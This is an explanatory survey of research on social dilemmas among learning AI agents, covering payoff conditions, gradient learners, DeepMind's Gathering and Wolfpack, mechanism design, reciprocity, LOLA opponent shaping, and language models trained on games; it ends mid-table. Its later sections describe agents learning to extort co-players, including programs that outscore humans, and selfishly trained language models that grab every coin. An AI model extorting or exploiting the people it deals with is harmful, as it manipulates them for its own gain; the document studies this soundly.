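# Cooperation among learning AI agents: mechanism design, social dilemmas and the risk of severe suffering

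## What is a social dilemma, and why do learning agents defect in one?

A social dilemma is a situation in which everyone does better if all cooperate, but each participant has some reason to defect. In climate policy, for example, one country's emissions hardly change the climate, so each country has an incentive to leave the cuts to the others. If every government does this, the emissions continue. Economists, biologists and political scientists have long studied social dilemmas among people, states and animals. Computer scientists also study them among learning agents, which are programs that adjust their behaviour step by step to collect more reward. When several agents learn side by side, each from its own reward, they can settle on an outcome that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached.

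Preventing this became a research question in its own right between 2018 and 2020. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) asked in *Adaptive Mechanism Design* how an outside agent could lead learners to cooperate by giving them extra rewards and punishments. Tobias Baumann explained his reasons for the work a few weeks later in a blog post, *Mechanism design for AI*. Technology has solved more and more of what he calls "man vs. nature" problems, and he expects the problems that agents pose for one another to outlast them. He also feared that conflicts between future AI systems might escalate until they caused suffering on a far greater scale than ever before, a possibility known as an s-risk.

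*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) is a research agenda on the same worry, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation that works on s-risks. It covers "cooperation failures" between powerful actors that are AI systems or use them: destructive conflict, coercion, and social dilemmas that go on destroying value for a long time. Clifton argues that many of these failures amount to mutual defection in a social dilemma, which is why games with two players and two moves matter to people concerned about war and extortion.

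In December 2020, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues) proposed a field called "Cooperative AI". It argued, in part, that AI researchers had focused on the wrong games, such as chess, Go and two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss and the players have no reason to cooperate. The overwhelming majority of the 144 distinct games possible between two players with two moves each involve some common interest. The paper also counted citations, using keywords to sort papers, which gives only a rough proxy. Around 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research.

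Dafoe and colleagues also distinguished cooperation from alignment, the problem of making a machine pursue what its user intends. Cooperation involves parties with different aims, and takes those aims as given. Solving alignment would therefore leave the dilemmas in place, because two assistants perfectly loyal to rival firms would still have conflicting aims.

*Mechanism design for AI* acknowledges that dilemmas between AI systems would be irrelevant if a single system quickly gained a decisive lead over everyone else, though Baumann thought that scenario relatively unlikely. Clifton agrees that having one dominant actor seems to make conflict less likely, but doubts that it is that simple, because scholars of international relations have disagreed so much about which distributions of power are safest.

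### Four payoffs and three games

The smallest model has two players who each choose once, at the same moment, between cooperating (C) and defecting (D). If the game looks the same from both sides, four numbers describe it. Both players receive R, the reward, if both cooperate, and P, the punishment, if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives T, the temptation, and the cooperator receives S, the sucker's payoff. The AI literature has mostly taken over the conditions that Michael Macy and Andreas Flache used in 2002. The game is a social dilemma if:

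1. R > P, so that mutual cooperation beats mutual defection;
2. R > S, so that mutual cooperation beats cooperating alone;
3. 2R > T + S, so that mutual cooperation beats an even chance of being the lone defector or the lone cooperator;
4. T > R or P > S, or both, so that there is some reason to defect.

The inequality 2R > T + S is the least obvious of these. Suppose R were 3, S were 0 and T were 7. Two players who took turns exploiting each other would then average 3.5 each per round, more than the 3 they would get by always cooperating, so mutual cooperation would no longer be the best joint behaviour.

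The two possible reasons to defect have names of their own. Greed is T − R, the gain from exploiting a cooperator. Fear is P − S, the loss that a player avoids by defecting when the other player defects. Which of them is present decides what kind of dilemma it is. Baumann and colleagues fixed R at 3 and P at 1 and obtained three classic games by varying the other two payoffs:

| Game | Both cooperate | One defects (defector, cooperator) | Both defect | Greed | Fear |
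|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 3 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3, 3 | 3.5, 2 | 1, 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 3, 3 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | −1 | 1 |

An arms race is the standard example of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both sides would gain if both disarmed, but neither wants to disarm alone. In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but a crash is the worst result for both. In Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together. Either can catch a hare alone, so a hunter who doubts the partner goes after a hare.

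A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own strategy. The Prisoner's Dilemma has exactly one, mutual defection, because a player who alone switches to cooperation drops from 1 to 0. In Stag Hunt, mutual defection is an equilibrium for the same reason, but so is mutual cooperation, because a player who defects from it drops from 3 to 2. Chicken has two equilibria in which one player defects and gets 3.5 while the other gives way and gets 2. The player who gives way would get only 1 by defecting, because the two would crash.

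Chicken also has an equilibrium in which both players randomise. With the payoffs in the table, each cooperates with probability 2/3, so they crash in one play out of nine. Clifton's version has harsher payoffs, in which a player loses 1 by giving way and 10 in a crash. Each player then cooperates nine times in ten, so the interaction can look peaceful for a long time, but their whole expected loss comes from the one play in a hundred that ends in a crash.

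There are two ways to judge how bad an equilibrium is. One is social welfare, the sum of the players' rewards, which in all three games is 6 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection. The other is whether a Pareto improvement is possible, meaning a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation raises welfare and is a Pareto improvement. In Chicken, moving from one defector and one cooperator to mutual cooperation raises welfare from 5.5 to 6, but it is not a Pareto improvement because the defector loses half a point. The defector therefore has no reason to welcome the change without compensation.

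### What a learner does

A learner needs very little machinery to fall into these equilibria. Its policy is the rule that gives its probability of each action, and in the experiments of Baumann and colleagues the policy has a single adjustable number, θ:

P(C) = exp(θ) / (1 + exp(θ))

At θ = 0 the agent cooperates half the time. At θ of about −1.1 it cooperates a quarter of the time, and as θ falls further the probability approaches zero but never reaches it. The agent learns by gradient ascent. At each step it calculates the slope of its own expected reward with respect to θ, multiplies it by a small constant called the step size, and adds the result to θ. This method does not require the agent to judge the other player or make a plan.

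In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the slope arises because cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 whatever the other player does. A cooperator gets 3 instead of 4 if the other player cooperates, and 0 instead of 1 if the other defects. Cooperating also raises the other player's payoff by 3, from 0 to 3 if the other cooperates and from 1 to 4 if the other defects. Biologists and game theorists often study this arrangement as the donation game. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* defines it as a game in which a player gives up an amount c to deliver a larger benefit b to the co-player. The Prisoner's Dilemma in the table is the donation game with c = 1 and b = 3, with one point added to every payoff.

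Write p for a player's own probability of cooperation and q for the co-player's. The player's expected reward is then

V = 1 − p + 3q

and its slope with respect to θ is −p(1 − p). The factor p(1 − p) is just the rate at which the probability moves when θ moves. The minus sign is the cost of cooperating. At p = 0.25, where Baumann and colleagues started their players, the slope is −0.1875, so the first update lowers θ by 0.1875 times the step size. The benefit of 3 appears nowhere in this slope, because it lands in the other player's account.

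The sum of both players' rewards is 2 + 2p + 2q. Its slope with respect to the same θ is +2p(1 − p), or 0.375 at the starting point. A small change in θ that raises the agent's own reward therefore lowers the sum by twice as much. The sum would rise towards 6 if both agents followed its slope, but it falls towards 2 because each agent follows the slope of its own reward.

The same calculation works for any payoffs. A learner's slope in a social dilemma of this form is

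−p(1 − p) × [q × greed + (1 − q) × fear]

so the pressure to defect is a weighted average of greed and fear, with the co-player's probability of cooperation as the weight. In the Prisoner's Dilemma greed and fear are both 1, and q drops out. In Stag Hunt the bracket equals 1 − 2q. A learner there moves towards defection if the other player cooperates less than half the time and towards cooperation if it cooperates more than half the time. In Chicken the bracket equals 1.5q − 1, so a learner moves towards cooperation until the other player cooperates with probability 2/3, and away from it beyond that.

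Baumann and colleagues let pairs of these learners play 4,000 episodes of each game, with ten runs per game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the probability of mutual cooperation ended at 0.004% and expected welfare at 2.024. Both figures correspond to each player cooperating about 0.6% of the time. In Stag Hunt, the probability of mutual cooperation also ended at 0.004%, and welfare at 2.00.

The Stag Hunt result is weaker evidence than it looks. Both players began at a probability of 0.25, below the one-half mark. By the formula above, two players who began at 0.6 would have learned to hunt the stag without help. For Stag Hunt, the experiment shows only that learners who start out distrusting each other continue to do so.

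The result was different again in Chicken, where mutual cooperation ended at 3.7% but welfare ended at 5.44, close to the total of 5.5 when one player defects and the other cooperates. Baumann and colleagues describe their learners as defecting with high probability when left alone, but in Chicken probably only one of the two did so, while the other learned to cooperate.

They also ran a Prisoner's Dilemma with ten players. A sole defector gets 4, a sole cooperator gets 0, and payoffs in between change linearly with the number of cooperators. Cooperating still lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the others' payoffs by 3 in total, which is now a third of a point for each of the nine. The players again converged to mutual defection. These results don't directly show what a language model will do when someone explains the game to it in words, because the model may not be following this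 gradient at all.

### When the co-player is learning too

The slope above treats the other player as fixed, but that player is learning by the same rule. At the start of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with both players at 0.25, each has an expected reward of 1.5. With a step size of 0.01, a learner's own first update raises its expected reward by about 0.00035, as the slope implies, but the co-player's simultaneous, identical update lowers it by about 0.00105. Both players therefore expect less than before, and their expected rewards keep falling until each is close to 1.

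An agent's environment is non-stationary if the results of its actions change while it learns. A second agent learning in the same environment has this effect, which can cause problems for methods designed for a single agent. Q-learning, for example, keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action leads to, and these estimates become outdated when the other agent changes its behavior. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022), a thesis that extends the 2018 paper, notes that Q-learning can fail when an opponent adapts to the history of the game.

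In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gives a learner a higher payoff whether its co-player's policy is fixed or changing, so non-stationarity does not explain defection. Even a learner with perfect knowledge of the other's policy would defect. A changing co-player matters more in Stag Hunt and Chicken, where the sign of the slope depends on how often the co-player cooperates. If a partner in Stag Hunt drifts from cooperating 60% of the time to 40%, the best direction for the learner flips from cooperating more to cooperating less.

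Repeating the Prisoner's Dilemma should encourage cooperation. Suppose an agent repeatedly plays against tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. By defecting, the agent gains 1 point now but loses 3 points in the next round, when tit-for-tat copies the defection. Even a fairly impatient agent therefore does best to cooperate throughout, as long as it values a reward in the next round at more than a third of the same reward now.

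*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) studies strategies, such as tit-for-tat, in which the probability of cooperating depends on the co-player's previous move. Even with these strategies available, pairs of learners that make selfish updates converge to mutual defection. A whole population of them does the same if all learn at the same rate, but a population with varied learning rates does much better. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) likewise finds that defection takes hold in a population when its members must play whomever they meet.

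Naive learners defect because the slope they follow omits some of the loss that defection causes. Defecting earns an extra point in the same round, but the loss comes later and can arise in two ways. First, if the co-player already follows something like tit-for-tat, the loss falls within the same run of play, and a patient learner can learn about it from experience. But when two learners start out more or less at random, neither has much reciprocity to lose, so defection looks good to both. Second, an agent that defects today makes its partner more likely to learn to defect, which lowers its own reward in all later games. A naive learner computes its slope with the co-player's parameters held constant, so it never counts this second loss, however patient it is.

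In small matrix games, where defecting is a single action with an immediate payoff, the gain from defection is easier to learn than the later loss of cooperation. A well-known 2017 experiment shows that this is not true in general.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

Outside a payoff table, defection is usually spread over many decisions. A fishing fleet that exhausts a shared stock does so through thousands of small decisions, some greedier than others, made while watching what the other fleets do. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) at the AI company DeepMind built games with these features in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. They started with the Markov game, in which the players' actions determine both their immediate rewards and the next state of the world. A player's payoff is the expected sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards multiplied by a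 discount factor for each step of delay.

A Markov game is a sequential social dilemma when its policies include a cooperative set and a defecting set, and the long-run payoffs between them (R, S, T and P) satisfy the four conditions for a social dilemma. Sorting policies into these sets requires a measurable trait, such as aggressiveness. Policies below one threshold count as cooperative, those above a higher threshold count as defecting, and those in between may count as neither.

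In Gathering, two players on a small grid collect apples, each worth 1 point. Apples grow back after a delay. Players can also fire a beam, and a player hit twice leaves the game for a while. Hitting someone earns no points, and its only benefit is having the apples to oneself until the other player returns, so Leibo and colleagues measured defection by how often agents fired the beam. They varied how quickly the apples grew back and how long a player stayed out, and trained the agents for 40 million steps in each setting.

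In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one wolf catches it, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward, and the reward is higher if both are near. Defection meant hunting alone. The experimenters varied the radius and the size of the bonus for a joint capture.

The agents were neural networks with two hidden layers of 32 units, small by later standards. Each learned by trial and error which actions brought reward. They were also independent learners, meaning that each treated the other as part of its environment.

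The agents learned different behavior in different environments. Those trained with scarce apples and long removals for agents hit by the beam used it heavily, while those trained with plentiful apples or short removals mostly left each other alone. In Wolfpack, a larger radius and a larger bonus led to more joint captures. Some wolves found each other first and then hunted together, while others found the prey first and waited beside it for their partner.

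Leibo and colleagues then calculated the payoff table from the agents' play. They treated policies from the peaceful settings as cooperators and policies from the harsh settings as defectors, matched them in all combinations, and averaged the rewards. Most of the Gathering settings that met the conditions for a dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Players could defect out of greed, to remove a rival and take all the apples, or out of fear of being the only peaceful player. Two aggressive players take turns knocking each other out, so each gets some time alone with the apples, but a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never does. Wolfpack also contained Prisoner's Dilemmas, as well as cases of Chicken and Stag Hunt.

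It is a stretch to say that the "cooperators" in Gathering learned restraint, because they trained in an environment where shooting brought little benefit. But this objection doesn't affect the comparison between the two games, which is the most useful part of the work. Many settings of Gathering and Wolfpack are the same game when judged by their payoff tables. Yet when the experimenters gave the agents larger networks instead of changing the environment, the agents became more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack.

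Leibo and colleagues explain this by the difference in how hard the skills are to learn. In Gathering, picking apples hardly requires attention to the other player, while hitting a moving rival with a beam does, so defection is the harder policy to learn and needs the extra capacity. In Wolfpack, hunting together takes coordination, and hunting alone is the easy default.

Patience also had an effect that the matrix games would not suggest. In both Gathering and Wolfpack, agents that discounted the future less defected more. In Gathering, the likely reason is that firing the beam earns nothing at the time but lets the agent collect more apples later. Patient agents stayed peaceful only where apples were so abundant that one player could not collect them as fast as they appeared. A larger store of past experience reduced defection in both games. In Gathering it helped the agents more with dodging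 than with aiming, and in Wolfpack it gave them more practice at coordinating.

Greater capability or foresight can make a learner more or less cooperative, depending on whether it helps the learner more with cooperating or with defecting. The experiments are nearly ten years old and the agents were tiny, which is a reason to distrust any particular curve in them. There is less reason to doubt this point, because it depends on the structure of the tasks rather than on the size of the networks.

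### What mechanism design means here

When the apples in Gathering grew back faster, the same selfish learning rule produced more peaceful agents. Mechanism design makes this kind of change on purpose. For learning agents, a mechanism is a change to the rules or payoffs of an interaction that is meant to make a better outcome stable. Baumann gives the example of the police and the courts, which make violence a poor choice even for people who feel no goodwill towards their neighbours.

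Economists usually associate the term with a narrower, classical problem, in which the designer does not know what the participants want and they may gain by misreporting it. In William Vickrey's 1961 auction, the model solution, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bidder who values the object at 10 has no reason to bid any other amount. A lower bid cannot reduce the price the bidder would pay and may lose the object when it could have been bought for less than 10, while a higher bid only adds the risk of paying more than 10. Because truthful bidding is the best policy, the designer can give the object to the person who values it most.

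For learning agents in a social dilemma, the difficulty for the designer is how the agents will change, even when everyone knows the payoffs and can see the actions. Classical theory typically looks for rules under which rational players, who can work out their best strategy, will choose well. A gradient learner works out only its next step, so the designer must arrange for each step to go in the right direction.

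*Mechanism design for AI* says that the academic field has come to concentrate on auction revenue through "some odd path dependency". This is a little unfair, since Baumann's own thesis lists social welfare beside revenue among the field's main goals, and cites earlier work on outside parties who pay players to behave differently and on incentives that protect a shared resource. But a payment scheme designed by an outsider is not guaranteed to work better than other arrangements. The thesis reports that neither state control nor private ownership has worked everywhere for common resources such as pastures and fisheries, and that the arrangements that lasted longest tended to develop locally, with clear boundaries and penalties that rise with repeated offences.

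Dafoe and colleagues distinguish two perspectives on all these problems. The individual perspective is concerned with making a single agent better at achieving its own goals among others. The planner perspective, which includes mechanism design, is concerned with raising the welfare of the whole group, usually by changing norms, institutions or incentives.

An outside planner may have to change little to get cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If it pays b to any player that cooperates, the learner's slope becomes p(1 − p)(b − 1), which is positive when b exceeds 1. With b = 1.5 and the players at their starting probability of 0.25, the slope goes from −0.1875 to about +0.094, and the same selfish rule that led both agents to defect now leads them to cooperate. We can work out the right payment here from the payoff table, but a planning agent that doesn't know it in advance must find it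 by watching the players learn.

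## Can agents learn to cooperate without outside help?

Many interactions have no planner to reward cooperation, but the players can change each other's incentives. One way is reciprocity, which means answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. Another is opponent shaping, in which an agent chooses its actions to influence how a co-player learns. Even a purely selfish agent can have reason to do either.

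### Tit-for-tat without a single move to copy

Tit-for-tat did best in the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. It loses little to a defector, gets the full benefit of cooperation from a cooperator, and is simple enough for a partner to see that defecting won't benefit them. But it works badly when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other copies the defection in the next round, the first copies that one in the round after, and they keep taking turns defecting. More forgiving versions avoid this by leaving some defections unpunished.

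Tit-for-tat also needs a move to copy, which may not exist outside a payoff table. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) looked for a strategy with the same virtues in Markov games, where cooperation and defection are long sequences of choices. Before meeting its partner, their agent learns two policies through self-play, in which copies of the agent practise against each other. The copies learn to defect when each receives only its own reward, and to cooperate when each receives the sum of both rewards.

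The agent starts the game with its cooperative policy and keeps an account of what the partner gains by departing from cooperation:

1. If the partner makes a move that the cooperative policy would not have made, the agent simulates the continuation of the game many times, half of them from the partner's actual move and half from the cooperative one. The difference in the partner's average reward is its gain from the move.
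2. The agent adds up these gains and goes on cooperating while the total stays below a threshold.
3. Once the total passes the threshold, the agent defects for long enough to cost the partner more than it gained. It then clears the account and returns to cooperation.

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested this on a game called Coins, in which a red and a blue player move around a small grid. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but if the coin has the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. When two of the new agents played each other, they averaged 63 points each per game, compared with 68 for two unconditional cooperators and 2 for two selfish agents. Against a selfish agent, the new agent scored 16 points less than a second selfish agent would have, while an unconditional cooperator scored 58 points less. The new agent's partner earned 33 points more by cooperating than by defecting, whereas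 an unconditional cooperator's partner earned 41 points more by defecting.

The experiments show why the agent judges its partner by gains rather than by moves. A comparison strategy switched to permanent defection as soon as its partner made a different move from the one its own cooperative policy prescribed. Two players using this strategy averaged only 2 points in Coins, the same as selfish agents, because there are many ways to cooperate and they treated any harmless difference as an attack.

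Lerer and Peysakhovich also fixed the new agent's strategy and trained a selfish learner against it in Coins. The learner came to cooperate, whereas learners trained against an unconditional cooperator or a defector learned to grab every coin.

All this assumes that the agent knows the partner's rewards and "cooperation" has an obvious meaning. Lerer and Peysakhovich define it as whatever maximises the sum of rewards, which is reasonable in symmetric games. If several ways to cooperate divide the gains differently, the players have to settle on one before either can tell who is cheating.

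### Degrees of cooperation

Switching between two policies is a blunt response to a partner that cooperates halfway. Baumann proposes a graded version in his thesis, called "gradual tit-for-tat". Write V₁ and V₂ for the expected rewards of the agent and its co-player. The agent maximises

V₁ + αV₂

where α runs from 0 (full defection) to 1 (full cooperation). The co-player is assumed to maximise V₂ + βV₁ with a weight β of its own. The agent estimates β and sets α equal to the estimate, so that it cares about the co-player as much as the co-player seems to care about it.

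Suppose that cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. If the agent gives the other player's payoff a weight of α, cooperation changes its objective by −1 + 3α, so it cooperates once α exceeds 1/3. Its choice is all-or-nothing when it has only one opportunity to help, but it can cooperate partially when it has many opportunities with different losses and gains. An agent with α = 0.5 helps whenever its own loss is less than half of the other side's gain, and refuses otherwise. Baumann compares this to laws, which forbid especially harmful acts but don't demand the greatest possible cooperation.

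He gives two ways to estimate β. One uses the co-player's actions. The agent starts with a probability for each possible β and updates it by Bayes' rule after each action a:

new P(β) ∝ P(a | β) × old P(β)

It is hard to estimate P(a | β), the probability that a co-player with weight β would take action a. An agent that misunderstands the environment, or misjudges how the co-player understands it, can mistake help for harm. For symmetric, fully observable games, Baumann suggests that the agent base its estimate on how it would itself act at each weight.

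This estimate can be slow to respond when a co-player stops cooperating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, suppose the co-player does what its β implies nine times out of ten and the opposite otherwise. If the agent starts with all values of β equally likely, its average estimate is 0.5. An opening defection lowers it to 0.26, below the threshold of 1/3, and the agent defects in reply, just as tit-for-tat would. But after ten cooperative moves, ten defections in a row only bring the estimate back to 0.5, and it takes an eleventh to bring it below 1/3. Because the update treats β as fixed and gives old moves the same weight as new ones, a co-player that has cooperated for long enough can then defect repeatedly before the agent retaliates.

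The second method uses the agent's own rewards and forgets the past faster. The agent keeps a running average G, which it updates after each reward r:

new G = τr + (1 − τ) × old G

It then looks for the β at which its expected reward, given its own α, would equal G. If G is too low for any β to explain, the estimate is 0. If G is too high, the thesis also gives 0, presumably a typo for 1. With this method, the agent doesn't have to interpret the co-player's actions, but it can mistake bad luck for hostility.

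The reward method assumes that an agent's expected reward falls as its own weight increases and rises as the other agent's weight increases, while total welfare rises with both. Baumann states this without proof, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma above it is true only in a weak sense. Raising β from 0.4 to 0.9 changes no action and therefore no reward, so the agent can't tell the two values apart. The thesis doesn't show that two learners using gradual tit-for-tat would reach cooperation, and it leaves experiments to future work, including comparisons with defectors, cooperators and other learning methods. Two agents that mirrored each other perfectly would stay at whatever level they started from, so Baumann suggests that an agent add a small bonus to its estimate, which would let such a pair move to a higher level.

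### Looking one step ahead at the co-player's learning

In the strategies described so far, the designer builds in the reciprocity. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) asked in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* whether reciprocity could come from the learning rule itself. Their method, LOLA, gives a selfish learner the added information that its co-player is about to learn too.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two policies, and let ∇₁ and ∇₂ be slopes with respect to them. A naive learner changes θ₁ by δ∇₁V₁, where δ is its step size. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise the reward it will get after the co-player's next update,

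V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), with Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂

where η is the co-player's assumed step size. For a small update this is approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂V₁

Foerster and colleagues take the slope of this expression with respect to θ₁, treating ∇₂V₁ as a constant. The LOLA agent's update is then

δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

The added term is the product of two quantities: how much the agent gains when the co-player's policy changes, and how much the agent can alter the direction of the co-player's learning by changing its own policy.

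In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma the added term is zero. Cooperation costs the co-player 1 point whatever the agent does, so the agent has no influence on the co-player's slope. This changes when the game repeats and the agent can respond to the last move. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability r after the co-player has cooperated and with probability s after it has defected, while the co-player cooperates with probability q in every round. Over a long game, the co-player's average reward per round is

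1 − q + 3[s + (r − s)q]

and its slope with respect to q is 3(r − s) − 1. The co-player learns to cooperate once r exceeds s by more than 1/3.

A naive agent lowers both r and s because it loses a point each time it cooperates. The LOLA term pushes r up and s down because both changes make cooperation more attractive to the co-player. If the agent adjusts these probabilities directly, starts with r and s equal, and faces a co-player that cooperates a quarter of the time, r rises overall when η is above about 0.03. The agent thus moves towards tit-for-tat without valuing the co-player's reward.

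Foerster and colleagues' 2017 experiments supported this in a small game, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. Each agent's policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. In 50 runs with exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat with 81% probability and averaged −1.06 per round, while naive pairs averaged −1.98. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from play, LOLA pairs still averaged −1.17.

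In separate runs with mixed pairs, each agent did better with LOLA whichever method its co-player used. LOLA raised an agent's reward from −1.99 to −1.28 against a naive learner, and from −1.54 to −1.04 against another LOLA agent. Agents that looked a further step ahead, and assumed that the co-player was also using LOLA, did no better. In Coins, LOLA agents chose their own colour about 80% of the time when they could read each other's parameters, but only about 60% when they had to infer them from behaviour.

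LOLA assumes that the other agent is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022), which introduces a method to remove this inconsistency, describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other and makes no allowance for being shaped. LOLA agents can even leave a stable solution they have already reached. *LOQA* (2024) describes another successor, which mixes LOLA with a more cautious look-ahead rule that has stronger convergence guarantees.

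### Extortion

When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, both did better than two naive learners would have, but the LOLA agent scored higher, at −1.28 to the naive learner's −1.54. An agent that can influence how another learns has no selfish reason to settle for an equal split.

William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 how unequal the split can be. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains, they proved that a player who remembers only the previous round can force a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs. The usual example has payoffs of 5 for a lone defector, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator. The extortioner follows this rule:

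| Previous round | Extortioner's payoff above 1 | Co-player's payoff above 1 | Probability that the extortioner now cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 | 4 | 1/2 |
| Only the co-player cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0, subtracting the extortioner's previous move from each probability gives −4/26, −13/26, 7/26 and 0. Each numerator equals the extortioner's payoff above 1 in that round minus three times the co-player's. Over a long game, these differences must average zero, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling. That is why the extortioner's average payoff above 1 is three times the co-player's, whatever the co-player does.

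A co-player that always defects gets 1, and so does the extortioner. If the co-player always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, earning about 3.73 and leaving the co-player 1.91. That is still the best the co-player can do, so a learner that follows its own reward will learn to cooperate fully with a player that is exploiting it. Reciprocity and extortion are on the same scale, because the strategy becomes tit-for-tat when the factor of three is replaced with one, as *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* notes.

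Extortion works badly when two extortionate players meet. Each demands three times the other's surplus, which is possible only if both surpluses are zero, so both end up with 1. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) similarly finds that extortion wins head-to-head contests but does poorly in large evolving populations, where generous strategies that forgive defection replace it.

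However, a population of evolving strategies may be the wrong comparison for one patient program that faces a series of people. In the laboratory experiments of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, extortionate programs outscored generous ones against human players when the games were long enough and the players knew they faced a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than the reward for mutual cooperation.

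### From extortion to cooperation

Extortioners with fixed strategies deadlock when they meet, but those that keep learning may not. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents that could both extort and be extorted, and found that they ended up cooperating. The main advance on LOLA is that these agents have no special rule for anticipating a co-player's updates.

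The game was a Prisoner's Dilemma of 100 rounds, in which each player scores 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector scores 2 and the cooperator loses 1. The agents were small neural networks with a memory of the whole game so far. Each played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy made of five random probabilities, the same kind of policy that Foerster and colleagues used. The agent had to work out which type of co-player it faced from the moves alone.

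Weis and colleagues trained agents with two methods. The first, a standard one, treats the other player as part of the environment. In the second, which they devised, a network learns to predict the whole course of play, and the agent uses these predictions to simulate 15 rounds ahead and favour the actions that turn out well. With both methods, the agents learned to cooperate across ten runs from different random starting points.

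The agents ended up in mutual defection after either of two changes to the set-up. In one, they knew from the start of each game whom they were facing, including the exact probabilities of any fixed strategy. In the other, they trained only against another learning agent. Cooperation therefore depended on agents having to find out during the game what kind of co-player they had.

To explain why, Weis and colleagues ran the process in three separate steps:

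1. They trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to identify a strategy during the game and to shift to the best response. This is in-context learning: the agent's behaviour adapts to what it has seen, though its parameters stay the same.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion. It played so that the frozen agent adapted by cooperating more, and took the larger share of the reward. It earned about 0.9 per round with the predictive method and about 1.25 with the standard one.
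3. They took two agents that had learned extortion and trained them against each other. Each pressed the other into cooperating more within a game. Training then reinforced the change from one game to the next, until both cooperated.

These agents avoid the deadlock of the fixed extortioners because each one also gives in to extortion. The random strategies in the mixed pool keep the agents adapting, since an agent that stopped would lose reward against them. In games from early in the mixed training, the agents tried to extort each other in the opening rounds and then cooperated more, which fits this explanation. The third step was less reliable with the standard training method. Pairs first moved towards cooperation, but some later went back to defecting.

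The fixed length of the game is a reason for caution. If both players know which round is the last, each should defect in it, and by the same reasoning in every earlier round. Weis and colleagues regard 100 rounds as a reasonable approximation of an endless game because their networks are small, but a more capable agent might learn to count the rounds and defect.

### Language models

The agents above started with no knowledge of human behaviour. A language model is trained on a great deal of writing about cooperation, and usually also to be helpful, so it might be less prone to defect. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning gradually leads such models to defect anyway. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to maximise their own rewards in three two-player games.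 In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with neutral labels for the moves, all the models' payoffs started above the level for mutual defection and gradually fell to it.

The most revealing game is Trust-and-Split, in which two players divide ten coins. Each holds a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, the other at 1. They exchange one message each and then state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their claims. The best joint plan is to report the hands honestly and give all the coins to the player who values them more, which earns each player an average of 50 per round. The selfishly trained models reported their hands honestly but then each claimed all ten coins, and they averaged 27.5.

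LOLA can't easily repair this, because its cost grows with the square of the number of parameters, and even a small language model has billions. Piche and colleagues adapted a cheaper method, Advantage Alignment. The "advantage" of an action is how much better it turned out than the agent expected. An ordinary learner reinforces an action at time t in proportion to its own advantage A₁(t). Advantage Alignment uses

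A₁(t) + κ × [sum of the agent's earlier advantages] × A₂(t)

where A₂(t) is the co-player's advantage, κ is a positive constant, and recent advantages count for more in the sum. If the agent has done well so far, training reinforces actions that benefit the co-player. If it has done badly, training reinforces actions that hurt the co-player. The formula favours reciprocity in any game where the trainer can measure both players' rewards.

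In Trust-and-Split, this produced the following average rewards per round, where a "cooperator" is a model trained on the sum of both players' rewards:

| Agent | Co-player | Agent's reward | Co-player's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
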